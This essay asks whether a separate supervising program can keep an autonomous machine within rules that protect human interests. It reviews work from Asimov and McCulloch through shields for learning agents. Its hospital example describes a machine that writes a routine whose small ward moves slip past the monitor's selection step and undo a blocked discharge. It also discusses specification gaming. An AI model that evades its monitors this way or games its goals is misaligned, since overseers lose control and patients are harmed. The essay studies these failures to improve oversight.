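# Can a supervising program guarantee that machines weigh human interests?

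## The proposal, the objection and where they came from

Autonomous machines choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, and their designers have long looked for ways to make them take human interests into account. One old proposal is to have a second program check the machine's important decisions against rules that express human values and stop any decision that breaks those rules. The standard objection is that a machine able to write programs could write one that overrides the rules.

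Suppose a hospital uses such a machine (the supervised system) to manage admissions. The machine reads referrals, forecasts how long each patient will stay, assigns beds and proposes discharges. A separate supervising program tests its important decisions before they take effect. The machine proposes to send an eighty-year-old woman home to free a bed for a surgical patient. The supervising program checks the rules, finds no record of anyone at home to look after her, and blocks the discharge.

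So far the arrangement works. But the hospital also lets the machine write software, because bed planning changes every winter and the hospital doesn't want to wait for a programmer. The machine writes a small scheduling routine that moves patients between wards. The supervising program has a selection step that decides which decisions are important enough to test, and it skips each of these moves as minor. Within a week, the moves have together emptied the bed that the blocked discharge would have emptied. Nobody has attacked the supervising program, and it still tests whatever reaches it, but it no longer affects who gets a bed.

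### The argument in premises

The proposal runs as follows.

1. An autonomous machine will take some decisions that matter greatly to people.
2. People can write rules that express the human interests at stake in those decisions.
3. A separate program can pick out the important decisions and test each one against the rules before the machine acts.
4. That program can block or replace every decision that fails the test.
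5. So the machine will carry out no important decision that disregards human interests.

Critics reply:

6. A machine that needs this much supervision is a creative system: it produces useful options that its designers did not list or foresee.
7. A creative system that can write programs can change its own program or write new ones.
8. After some of those changes, or once some of those new programs are running, the rules would no longer govern what the machine does.
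9. Nobody can rely on the supervising program to recognise and stop every one of them.
10. So nobody can guarantee step 5.

An override, in this argument, is any change or new program of the kind that step 8 describes. It can happen through self-modification, when a system changes its own program, goals or learned parameters, or through a successor program, which the system writes either to replace the old program or to run beside it. The hospital's scheduling routine is a successor program, even though the machine that wrote it goes on running as before. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) considered both routes. He remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better replacement for itself, and that people could get round this by letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Good was looking for a way to get the improvement. Someone who wants the rules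 to last needs a separate defence against each route, because locking the machine's own code does not restrict the code it writes for other computers.

An obvious reply to the critics is that writing a program is itself an important decision, so the supervising program should test that too. The reply is good, but it makes the proposal depend almost entirely on step 9. The supervising program now has to judge what a piece of software will do when it runs, which is much harder than judging whether a patient has someone at home.

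Step 8 of the critics' argument concerns only what a machine could do. To conclude that a machine would do it, the critics need a further premise about its goals or about accidents, and the argument above contains neither. A hospital might reasonably accept a supervising program that misses one bad discharge in a million. An override differs from a single missed discharge because it can also remove every later decision from the program's control.

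### Forbidding and weighing

The rules in step 2 can either set constraints or weigh interests. A constraint forbids an option whatever its benefits. Weighing gives each affected interest a weight and compares totals, so a gain to one person can outweigh a loss to another. Suppose the early discharge would lower the old woman's welfare by 5 units, raise the surgical patient's by 4 and raise that of the next person in the queue by 3. With equal weights the total is 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, and the discharge goes ahead. If the woman's interest gets double weight, the total is 4 + 3 − 10 = −3, and she stays in hospital. A constraint against unsafe discharges would block the discharge without any calculation.

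The ethicist Michael LaChat favored "do no harm" in his 1986 article *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*. He argued that almost everyone concedes that the duty not to harm is more stringent than the duty to do good, and he associated utilitarianism with a readiness to risk harming a few to benefit many. But he also drew on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed the duties of promise keeping, truth telling, reparations, justice, gratitude, beneficence, not harming and self-improvement. Every duty on the list has exceptions, so it may bind in one situation and give way in another. A programmer who typed in Ross's list would therefore still have most of the work to do, which is to specify how to decide which duty gives way.

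Weighing interests poses a further difficulty because it requires putting them all on one scale. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch gave a reason to doubt that such a scale always exists in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a paper he read in New York in 1952 and published in 1956. He reported that male rats kept for a time without food or sex prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. No numbers can represent these preferences, because food would have to be worth more than itself. McCulloch called this arrangement a heterarchy, in contrast to a hierarchy, and showed that a nervous system of six cells could produce it. He saw no reason to expect a hierarchy to have greater survival value. The designer of a weighing program can still impose a scale on such preferences, but the totals will then depend on a scale that the people concerned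 did not choose.

### Rules inside the machine

The ten-step argument is a reconstruction from several authors' work. The earliest put the rules inside the machine and did not include a second program.

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, first set out in his 1942 short story "Runaround", are the most famous example. In *A Question of Responsibility*, the journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop (1987) recalls that Asimov had tired of stories in which robots turn on their creators, and wanted robots that were "machines designed by engineers", with the laws imprinted in their brains as safeguards. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

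Laws of this kind are internal constraints, rules that are part of a system's own goals or trained dispositions. The supervising program in the hospital enforces external constraints, which are not part of the machine's own goals. If someone switches off the supervising program, the admissions machine will send the old woman home, because nothing in its goals counts against doing so.

Asimov went on to write stories in which the laws go wrong without a robot rewriting its own program. The University of Michigan's *Beyond Asimov* describes two. In "Escape!" the robot expert Susan Calvin weakens the First Law so that a super-intelligent robot can design a faster-than-light ship, even though the voyage temporarily kills its pilots. In "The Evitable Conflict" the machines that run the world's economy interpret the First Law as protecting humanity as a whole. Asimov later turned that interpretation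 into a "Zeroth Law", which ranks above the other three and might let a robot harm one person for the good of humanity. This makes the constraint something close to weighing. In a scene from *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), recounted by Scientific American, a robot gets into trouble by following the laws as written. Bullies order him to take himself apart, the Second Law obliges him to obey, and the First stops him from defending himself because he would have to hurt them. These stories are fiction and prove nothing about real machines, but they show that a rule can keep its wording while an operator's adjustment or a new interpretation changes what it forbids.

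McCulloch's account was closer to engineering. He imagined machines that play chess against one another by radio, with circuits that make them seek out opponents and try to win. He sorted them by how they come to follow the rules. A "virtuous" machine is wired so that it can play only by the rules. A "moral" machine has the rules in its program from the start. An "ethical" machine, the kind that interested him most, starts without the rules in its wiring or its program. Its opponents stop playing whenever it makes an illegal move, and because it is built to seek out games, it works out the rules by induction from what makes them stop.

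Unlike the other two, the ethical machine can learn Go, checkers or whatever game its society plays, but the rules it learns are always tentative. In chess, it will infer early on that nobody may move two pieces at once, and will be proved wrong the first time an opponent castles. If an opponent cheats in a consistent way, it will learn the cheating as a rule. A hospital machine that learned its rules from the staff would have the same weakness, and would learn the shortcuts of a busy ward along with the policy.

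The closest thing to outside enforcement in McCulloch's paper is that opponents refuse to keep playing with a machine that breaks the rules. This works only while the machine has no one else to play with, because a machine that could find or build more tolerant opponents would have no further reason to follow the rules.

Waldrop gave the subject its name. He argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think explicitly about which values to build in, and he called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics". He pointed to a possible method in the work of Jaime Carbonell, whose programs reasoned under a hierarchy of goals that steered them in some directions and away from others. A designer could put ethical goals into such a hierarchy. Waldrop thought the hard part would be defining the ethical concepts precisely.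 Twenty years later, in *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) treated building an ethical agent as a research field and warned their colleagues that ethics looks easy only because everyone makes ethical decisions every day.

### One machine against another

*Social implications of intelligent machines*, a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, comes closest to proposing a separate machine as the safeguard. Gregory was an experimental psychologist who had helped to found the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh. He suggested that programmers could build in restraints common to all human societies, and that people could use machines against the dangers of other machines. Together these suggestions come close to steps 2 to 4, in which one machine holds another to rules that almost everyone shares.

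Gregory also saw a drawback in fixed rules, which would bind people to the values of the past. This objection is separate from the problem of override, and it is strongest when the supervising program works perfectly. A hospital that had locked in its admissions rules in 1971 would still be turning patients away on the priorities of that year. The remedy is to let somebody change the rules, but the machine might then use any amendment procedure to get round them, so the supervising program has to tell an authorised change from one that the machine has arranged.

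He also had doubts about machines as judges. According to Powell's (2023) history of the period, *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, he used the example of a machine judge to argue that nobody can settle the questions a judge faces by quantifying outcomes, because they are moral questions. If he was right, a supervising program would have trouble weighing interests in the first place. LaChat was more hopeful. He took four marks of an ideal moral judge from the philosophical literature: knowledge of all the relevant facts, freedom from bias, freedom from disturbing passions, and the ability to imagine vividly how the people involved feel. He thought one could argue that an unemotional machine would do better than a person on the first three. Empathy was harder, but he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have it. A supervising program doesn't have to be an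 ideal judge, since it only has to catch decisions that break its rules. But somebody still has to tell it what counts as a "safe" discharge, which raises part of Gregory's worry again.

Donald Michie, the head of the Edinburgh department, used the paper to win funding for a conference on the social implications of machine intelligence, which met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. Powell found in the archives that the ten participants listed, among other risks, "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and the disregard of human values by autonomous networks running cities. The hospital machine would be an example of either risk. The participants proposed no remedy. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, said it was too early to speculate, and the group signed a guarded conclusion that committed nobody to further work.

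In *Social implications of intelligent machines*, an article based on chapter 15 of her book *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (1977) reused Gregory's title and went on to examine precautions that programmers might take in writing and presenting their programs. Changing how a program presents itself is a different safeguard from a rule about what it may do. For example, a clerk can more easily overrule a machine's forecast of a patient's stay if the program shows that the forecast is only a guess.

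Good, who later wrote about an "ethical machine" of his own, thought in 1962 that several very capable machines might come into conflict, and wanted a single one under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two would probably make contact by satellite and decide to connect themselves together. He welcomed this as a possible route to world government. It would defeat Gregory's suggestion, because a supervising program that merged with the machine it supervised would no longer be supervising it.

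### What creativity adds

Gregory defined intelligence as appropriate novelty, and this definition provides much of the support for step 6. If an intelligent machine comes up with new and fitting options, a list of forbidden acts drawn up in advance is likely to omit some of them. Boden later made the point more precise in *The Creative Mind* (1990) by distinguishing between exploring the possibilities that a set of rules allows and changing the rules. An admissions machine is exploring when it finds an unusual but permitted arrangement of beds. If it instead changes what counts as an arrangement of beds, the supervising program may be left testing for things that no longer happen.

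In *What if*, Rolf and Crook discuss robots that generate new goals, beyond both their initial programming and their past experience. They conclude that people might have to accept human-like ethical failures from machines that reach human-level autonomy, which is far short of a guarantee that machines will weigh human interests.

McCulloch also described the means of escape in his paper, though he did not present them as a danger. Most computers of his day read their instructions from one tape and kept the numbers they worked on in a separate store. Such a machine operates on the numbers and never on the instructions, so "it does not alter its program". In the universal machine that Alan Turing had described, a single tape holds both, the same mark can serve as instruction and as data, and the machine can erase marks and print new ones. Together, these features are enough to let the machine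 modify its own program.

On successor programs, McCulloch drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had argued that a machine above a certain complexity can make machines no simpler than itself. A general-purpose computer combined with an assembling device and a copier for the computer's tape can collect parts, put together a second machine like itself, copy the program into it and set it loose. McCulloch added that if the first machine can learn, it can also make machines better adapted to their surroundings than it is. He did not ask whether such a machine would pass on its rules. By 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel were arguing about whether a machine could depart from its makers' intentions at all.

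### The parts of the proposal

The proposal has six parts, each of which can fail while the others hold: the rules; the check that compares decisions with the rules, including its selection step; the judgement the check has to make about programs; the protection of the check against the machine; the machine's motives for keeping or removing the rules; and the guarantee, which is a claim that the rules will hold, plus the conditions under which someone has proved or supported that claim.

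## Writing human interests down as rules

Before a supervising program can test a decision, somebody has to give it a standard that takes a description of the decision and returns a verdict. The easiest standard to write is a prohibition. To apply "never send home a patient who has nobody to look after her", the program needs only one fact about one patient, and it can ignore the other ways the machine might have used the bed. Applying "weigh the interests of everyone affected" requires knowing whom the decision affects, what each option would do to each of them, how to put those effects on one scale and how much each person counts. The program also has to compare the decision with the alternatives, because a decision that scores 30 may be the best or the worst available.

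In *Ethical Machines* (1982), twenty years after his remarks on self-improving machines, Good split the problem into defining the ethical principles and building a machine that obeys them. The objection that a machine could override its rules applies only to the second part. A machine that could never change its rules would still treat people badly if the rules were wrong.

The obvious candidate for the principles is to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. For each option *a*, the machine multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by its probability and adds up the results, EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). It picks the option with the highest total. If utility is measured in years of life, a treatment with an 80 per cent chance of giving a patient 25 more years, and otherwise none, has an expected utility of 0.8 × 25 = 20 years for her.

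Good saw four difficulties in applying this rule to people. People's interests are hard to compare because nobody can observe whether a year of life means as much to one patient as to another. The rule also leaves open whether the machine should count the hospital's own patients, the whole region or everyone. People who don't exist yet may have claims too, for instance on money that a hospital could spend this year or save for new equipment. And animals can suffer, so a designer who leaves them out has taken a position on whether their suffering matters.

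He also held that an ethical machine should do more than obey. An obedient admissions machine would send the eighty-year-old woman home if a harassed manager told it to. Good proposed that people give the machine examples of human conduct and ethical discussion instead of written principles. The machine would infer consistent principles from the examples and work out what follows from them. McCulloch's ethical machine had learned the rules of chess in a similar way, but without any arguments to learn from.

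### Three patients and two dialysis places

Good's test case was a shortage of dialysis machines, which do the work of failed kidneys. Suppose a hospital can treat only two of three patients. Treatment would give the first 20 more years of life, the second 12 and the third 10, and whoever goes without will die soon.

Every way of filling the two dialysis places leaves one patient to die, so the inaction clause of Asimov's First Law forbids every allocation. It also forbids leaving the places empty. A supervising program that enforced this rule would block each allocation, and no patient would receive dialysis.

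One repair is to have the rule rank options instead of only forbidding them. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a robot that sees a person walking towards something dangerous and considers several points at which it could step in the way. Under the paper's version of the First Law, one option is better than another if it keeps the person further from the danger, so there is always a "least worst" choice for engineers to verify. In the dialysis case, ranking allocations by the number of patients left untreated puts those with empty places last, but the three full allocations tie because each leaves one person out.

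Suppose the third patient's need is the most urgent. Adding up life-years breaks the tie, and so does adding them up with extra weight for that patient, but the two sums give different answers.

| Patients treated | Patient left out | Total with equal weights | Total with the third patient's weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Third | 32 | 32 |
| First and third | Second | 30 | 40 |
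| Second and third | First | 22 | 32 |

With equal weights, the second patient gets a place and the third dies. With the doubled weight, the third gets the place and the second dies. The answer changes as soon as the weight passes 1.2 (10 × 1.2 = 12). A person's life therefore depends on whether urgency should raise a patient's weight by more than a fifth, and few, if any, ethicists would claim to know that. Scope can also change the answer. If the machine keeps equal weights but also counts a fourth patient, in the next town, who would gain 15 years, the best total becomes 20 + 15 = 35 and neither the second nor the third patient gets a place.

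One possible way to find the weights is to ask people. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. The interviewees disagreed about which facts matter and how much. Ten used thresholds or otherwise gave a fact uneven weight across its range, which a plain weighted sum cannot represent. For example, someone who gives no extra weight to gains beyond ten years would see the three dialysis patients as equal, at 10 each. Four interviewees changed their opinions during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, some adding that more information about the patients might change their minds. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is. But the usual methods of eliciting moral preferences often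 fit them with a weighted sum, and they assume that people's preferences are stable, which was false for several interviewees.

### What a planner may disturb and must restore

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) deliberately used constraints instead of weights. An agent with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches its goal without violating any of them, whereas an agent with a utility function has to look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan.

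In "The First Law of Robotics" (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni imagined a software robot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The robot succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. To prevent this, they added two kinds of condition to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. Here W₀ is the initial state, W₁ to Wₙ are the states after each of *n* actions, and C is any statement about the world.

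- **dont-disturb(C):** if C is true in W₀, it must be true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- **restore(C):** if C is true in W₀, it must be true again in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

The first kind of condition overrides the user's orders, and the user's orders override the second kind. So no order can justify destroying a document, but an order can justify leaving a file uncompressed if there is no other way to carry it out.

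To protect the documents, a designer writes a dont-disturb condition requiring every item to be on backup tape or still on the disk. When the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex, it compares the effects with the condition and finds that deletion would break it unless a copy is on tape. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses. It can "disavow" the violation if the effect was already true before it started. If the harmful effect happens only in certain circumstances, it can "confront" the violation by preventing those circumstances. It can "evade" the violation by making the rest of the condition true. Otherwise it must "refuse" the action and look for another way to reach the goal. Here the file exists and deletion always removes it, so the planner can either copy the file to tape first (evade) or find disk space elsewhere (refuse).

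Each check is fast, and the time it takes grows with the number of effects the action has multiplied by the length of the condition. The conditions only forbid the agent to make things worse, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. This means they never contradict one another. It also means that if a file that ought to be private is already public when the agent starts work, the agent has no duty to fix it.

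The same feature makes the conditions useless in the dialysis unit. Weld and Etzioni assume that their planner has complete and correct information, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. A patient's death from lack of treatment is therefore not an effect of the plan. A condition against disturbing a patient's life would permit all three allocations, and it would also permit leaving both places empty. Asimov's law forbade every option, but Weld and Etzioni formalised only half of it.

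They knew the other half was missing, and considered extending the conditions to other agents, so that the software robot would also stop a user called Sam from deleting his own documents. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. They also worried that a robot with such a duty might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

Weld and Etzioni also had trouble with trade-offs. Some goals legitimately use things up. A designer could tell the agent to use as little as possible, but the agent might then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least, which they had wanted to avoid. There is a similar gap in restore. The planner first finds a way to reach the goal, then tries to clean up, and abandons any clean-up it can't manage. It may therefore choose a route that leaves a permanent mess when a clean route existed. This would happen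 more often on a hospital ward than in software or in kitchens, where Weld and Etzioni thought it would be rare because most actions are reversible.

### Learning a ranking of duties from cases

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) tried Good's suggestion of learning from examples on a small scale. They wanted machines to balance duties against one another but didn't want to choose the balance themselves. They began with duties like those Ross listed. Their program, GenEth, uses cases in which ethicists agree about the right action to work out which duty should give way.

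Each possible action is represented by a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A number is positive if the action satisfies that duty and negative if it violates it. A case is the preferred action's list minus the other action's list. The program infers a principle from a set of cases. The principle consists of several alternative tests, each of which sets a minimum for some of the differences. One action counts as preferable to another if the differences between them pass at least one test.

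One example is a car that can take control from its driver. Its five duties are, in order, to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. In one case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Taking control scores (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (0, 0, 1, −1, 1). Leaving the driver alone is right, so the case is represented by the scores for that action minus the scores for taking control, which gives (0, 0, 2, −2, 2). In another case, the driver is going far over the limit for no apparent reason. Taking control is right, and subtracting the scores for leaving the driver alone gives (0, 0, −2, 4, 0).

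From six such cases the program inferred that an action is preferable if any of these holds:

- it does at least one point better at staying in lane;
- it does at least one point better at preventing collisions;
- it does at least one point better at preventing imminent harm;
- it does at least one point better on the speed limit and no more than one point worse on imminent harm;
- it is no more than one point worse on lane, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm.

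The exception for the drive to hospital came from the cases, and nobody entered a weight for speeding. Because the tests are thresholds, this representation can also express some of the judgements of Keswani's interviewees that a weighted sum cannot.

But the principle can contradict itself. In one of the six cases, a person is standing in front of the car, the driver hasn't braked and there is no room to change lanes, so the car should take control. If the next lane were clear, the car could swerve into it. Swerving would then score (0, −1, −1, 0, 1), and leaving the driver alone would score (0, 1, 1, 0, −1). Swerving is preferable because it scores two points higher on preventing imminent harm, but leaving the driver to hit the pedestrian is also preferable because it scores two points higher on staying in lane. The principle ranks each action above the other, so a supervising program that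 relied on it could approve whichever one the car proposed.

The Andersons say that six cases don't cover everything a driving system might face, and GenEth could narrow the rule if an ethicist gave it this seventh case. But someone first has to think of the case, and because the rule fits all six examples perfectly, nothing in them would prompt anyone to look for it.

To test the method, the Andersons put 28 dilemmas to five ethicists. The dilemmas covered reminding patients to take medicine, deciding whether to press a patient who refuses treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123, or 88 per cent, matched the program's, and a majority agreed with the program on every dilemma. The result is weaker than it looks, partly because one of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of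 112, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the dilemmas were also cases that the program had learned from. The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, the area closest to the admissions machine's work.

The method also needs somebody to supply the scores. In the dialysis unit, an ethicist would have to decide whether the third patient's urgency is a 1 or a 2, and whether 12 extra years are a larger benefit than 10 or an equal one. The difficult judgment is now in setting the scores rather than the weights, and the program takes the scores as given.

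### Can any finite list be enough?

Many researchers doubt that anyone can capture human values in a list of rules, however long. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for learning agents, cites Weld and Etzioni as an example of specifying safety constraints one by one, and calls this practice labour-intensive and brittle. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the point with a robot that might knock over a vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but may have no feasible way to identify every other disruption the robot could cause. The paper suggests instead penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a limited budget of impact. Many such proposals measure change against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. That may save the vase, but it would be a poor guide in the dialysis unit,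 where keeping two people alive is a large change.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives a reason to think that a longer list won't help. A system that pursues a formal goal will pursue what the goal specifies, which may poorly match what people meant. His example is a proposal by Bill Hibbard, since withdrawn, to build a machine that maximises signs of happiness in human faces, voices and bodies. The easiest way to produce such signs is to manufacture huge numbers of tiny smiling puppets. If the designer then requires the signs to come from real humans, the machine can drug them. If the designer forbids drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Each patch blocks one method, but the machine is still maximising the same signs, so it switches to the easiest method that remains.

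Soares writes about superintelligent machines and assumes without argument that human values are complex and that losing one component could destroy most of what people care about. He also gives a more modest example that doesn't depend on either assumption. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a simple search algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The experimenters hadn't thought of this possibility, so they hadn't forbidden it.

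Soares's argument bears on external constraints. Suppose the admissions machine's goal is to free as many beds as possible. The supervising program blocks unsafe discharges, so the machine moves patients between wards, as it did with its scheduling routine. If the hospital adds a rule about moves, the machine might start turning people away, because none of the rules gives it a reason to care about patients.

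Learning the rules from examples doesn't avoid the problem, since the examples are a finite list too. A system that has seen happy people labelled as good and suffering people labelled as bad may conclude that anything human-shaped that looks happy is good. Nobody thinks to include a smiling puppet labelled "worthless", because the point seems too obvious. The learned terms can also lose their meaning. Soares describes a machine that programmers train to make diamond, which they define by how carbon atoms bond. The machine later adopts a better theory of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model contains no "carbon atoms", so the instruction no longer applies to anything.

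The Andersons answer the objection about finite lists by arguing that a machine that reminds patients to take their pills needs only the morality relevant to that task, on which ethicists mostly agree. They add that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another, and that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have reached no consensus. Susan Leigh Anderson (2007), in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, accepts that experts may always disagree about some dilemmas, but she thinks they do agree on many others.

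General consultations turn up much less agreement than discussions among ethicists about pill reminders. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, while another was that nobody should train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

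However, allocating dialysis is also a narrow domain with plenty of experts. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. A hospital that relied on consensus would first have to decide whose consensus to follow. The Andersons' distinction doesn't help either, because a machine that allocates scarce treatment decides how one patient fares against another, and they expect less agreement on such decisions.

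Agreeing on the wording of a rule may not settle much, even in a very narrow domain. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a grid of nine cells and told it to keep the cube out of the middle one. They then scored the same 400 runs under several readings of that rule. The robot complied in 97.8 per cent of runs if only the cube's centre counts, and only at the moments when the planner checks, but in 65.5 per cent if every part of the cube counts along its whole path. Both are faithful readings of "keep out", and the team discovered how many such readings there were only by building the system. Factual errors also caused trouble. In the full experiment, a further rule told the robot to get the cube out of the middle cell if it was already there. That rule took effect 129 times,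 but in 68 of those cases the cube was elsewhere and the robot had misjudged its position.

"Safe discharge" has more readings than "keep out of the middle cell". It could require someone to be at home that day, or all week, or someone able to lift the patient. He and colleagues found that a language model moved between readings of a single rule. They gave GPT-4 Asimov's three laws and put it in charge of a lift. After earlier passengers told it about a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors, a couple got in and asked for the lobby. The model locked them in the lift to protect them. When later told that some time had passed, it weighed harm against good instead of applying the rule as a constraint, and let them out because keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

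This part of the problem can be reduced. He and colleagues borrowed two methods from the law. They revised ambiguous rules until interpreters disagreed less about how to apply them, and they gave interpreters instructions for reading the rules, much as courts have conventions for reading statutes. Both methods made judgements significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Consistent interpreters can still all be wrong, but a hospital could find out before installation whether its staff disagree about what "safe" means.

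A supervising program can therefore use consensus in a narrow field when people have listed a few options in advance, such as reminding the patient now or waiting an hour. The consensus is much less useful when the machine invents the options, because the ethicists agreed about the cases they had seen. The Andersons' rule is that the machine should not decide cases outside the consensus. In the dialysis unit, the doctors would then decide. Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed would probably approve, since 17 of the 20 wanted AI used cautiously in such decisions, with substantial human oversight.

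## How a supervising program tests a decision

Suppose the hospital has agreed on its rules, and the admissions machine again proposes to send the eighty-year-old woman home. The supervising program has to take that proposal through five steps before anyone acts on it.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | every decision the machine proposes | the decisions that need testing |
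| Prediction | one proposed decision and the facts of the case | its likely consequences, ideally with probabilities |
| Comparison | the consequences and the rules | the rules it would break, or a score |
| Verdict | the broken rules or the score, and a threshold | allow, block or refer to a person |
| Enforcement | the verdict | the action that actually takes place |

The selection step picks out the woman's case because the hospital tests every discharge. The prediction step uses her records to estimate a 30 per cent chance of a bad fall in the first week. The comparison step finds that the discharge would break the rule about patients with nobody at home. The verdict is to block the discharge, and the enforcement step keeps the order from reaching the ward.

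Enforcement can take the form of a veto, which stops an action, or a substitution, which replaces it with another, such as discharging a patient with daily visits from a nurse. A veto is easier to program, but it protects people only where doing nothing is safe. Keeping a patient in the hospital for another night is usually safe, but a car heading for a wall has to brake or turn at once.

### Arkin's ethical governor

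The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an early supervising program for armed robots. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within its limits. It sits between the part of the robot that chooses actions and the parts that carry them out. The governor tests every proposal to use lethal force and nothing else.

The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It compares these with a list of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the orders for the mission, and a list of obligations to use force. It permits force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so the default is to hold fire. The governor does some weighing after it applies these constraints. It looks for the option that would do the least damage to bystanders and buildings, and allows more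 damage if the target is more important. If no option passes, it blocks the attack and sends the reason to the robot's planner, and the robot resumes its mission.

Arkin's team tested this in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the rule protecting cultural property stopped the attack because the soldiers were in a cemetery. In another, an enemy convoy stood close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found and permitted an attack that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The team made up the figures for damage and importance, so the scenarios show only that the governor follows its rules when its evidence is right. The design relies on the robot to distinguish combatants from civilians and to estimate its confidence accurately. If the robot mistook the hospital for a warehouse, the governor could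 apply every rule correctly and still permit an attack on it.

Winfield, Michael and colleagues note in an editorial on machine ethics that Arkin did not test the governor on real robots. They also describe a later version for health care, in which a robot watches a patient talking to an adviser. If the adviser recommends a medicine that the patient has reacted to before, the robot warns them. It does nothing further to enforce the warning, and the people in the room decide what to do.

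### A robot that simulates its next move

Arkin's governor relies mostly on present facts, such as what stands near the target. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that relies more on prediction. Its "consequence engine" is a simulator of the robot and its surroundings. Twice a second, the engine simulates about 30 possible moves over the next ten seconds and scores the danger to everyone involved from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

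Suppose the robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 for danger and the person scores 10, because she falls in. If it goes straight on, both fall in and both score 10. If it turns right, it bumps into her at low speed, which scores 4 for each of them but keeps her out of the hole. The rule is that if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the move that is least dangerous for her, which here is turning right.

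In the experiments, a second robot played the person, and the hole was a marked area on the floor. With one person in danger, the first robot intercepted her in every run, though Winfield and his co-authors don't say how many runs there were. They then added a second person, equally far from the hole, and did 33 runs. The robot saved one person in 16 of them, both in 3 and neither in 14.

The robot had enough time to save someone in those 14 runs. Winfield (2014), in a blog post about the experiment, explains that it would start towards one person, notice the other and turn round, by which time it was too late to save either. He called this "dithering". The team had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. A rule telling the robot to finish the rescue it has started would probably have prevented many of the failures.

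But the failures have a more general cause than the missing rule. Going towards either person was reasonable at each half-second, yet the robot's choices together saved nobody. A supervising program that tests decisions one at a time can approve all of them and still get a bad result. We also learn little about perception from the experiment, because a tracking system supplied the robots' positions and the team had given the robot the location of the hole.

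### Shields

A simulator that looks ten seconds ahead cannot prevent an accident if the last chance to do so comes a minute before it. A shield deals with this by working out the dangerous situations in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed shields for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The designer supplies a simplified model of what the environment can do and rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always be true or must be true next.

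The algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment. It finds every state from which the system can follow the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay put for three seconds after each change. The supervising program, called a shield, blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres. A program that checked only the current level would let the agent open the valve at 95 litres, and then no permitted action could be relied on to prevent an overflow.

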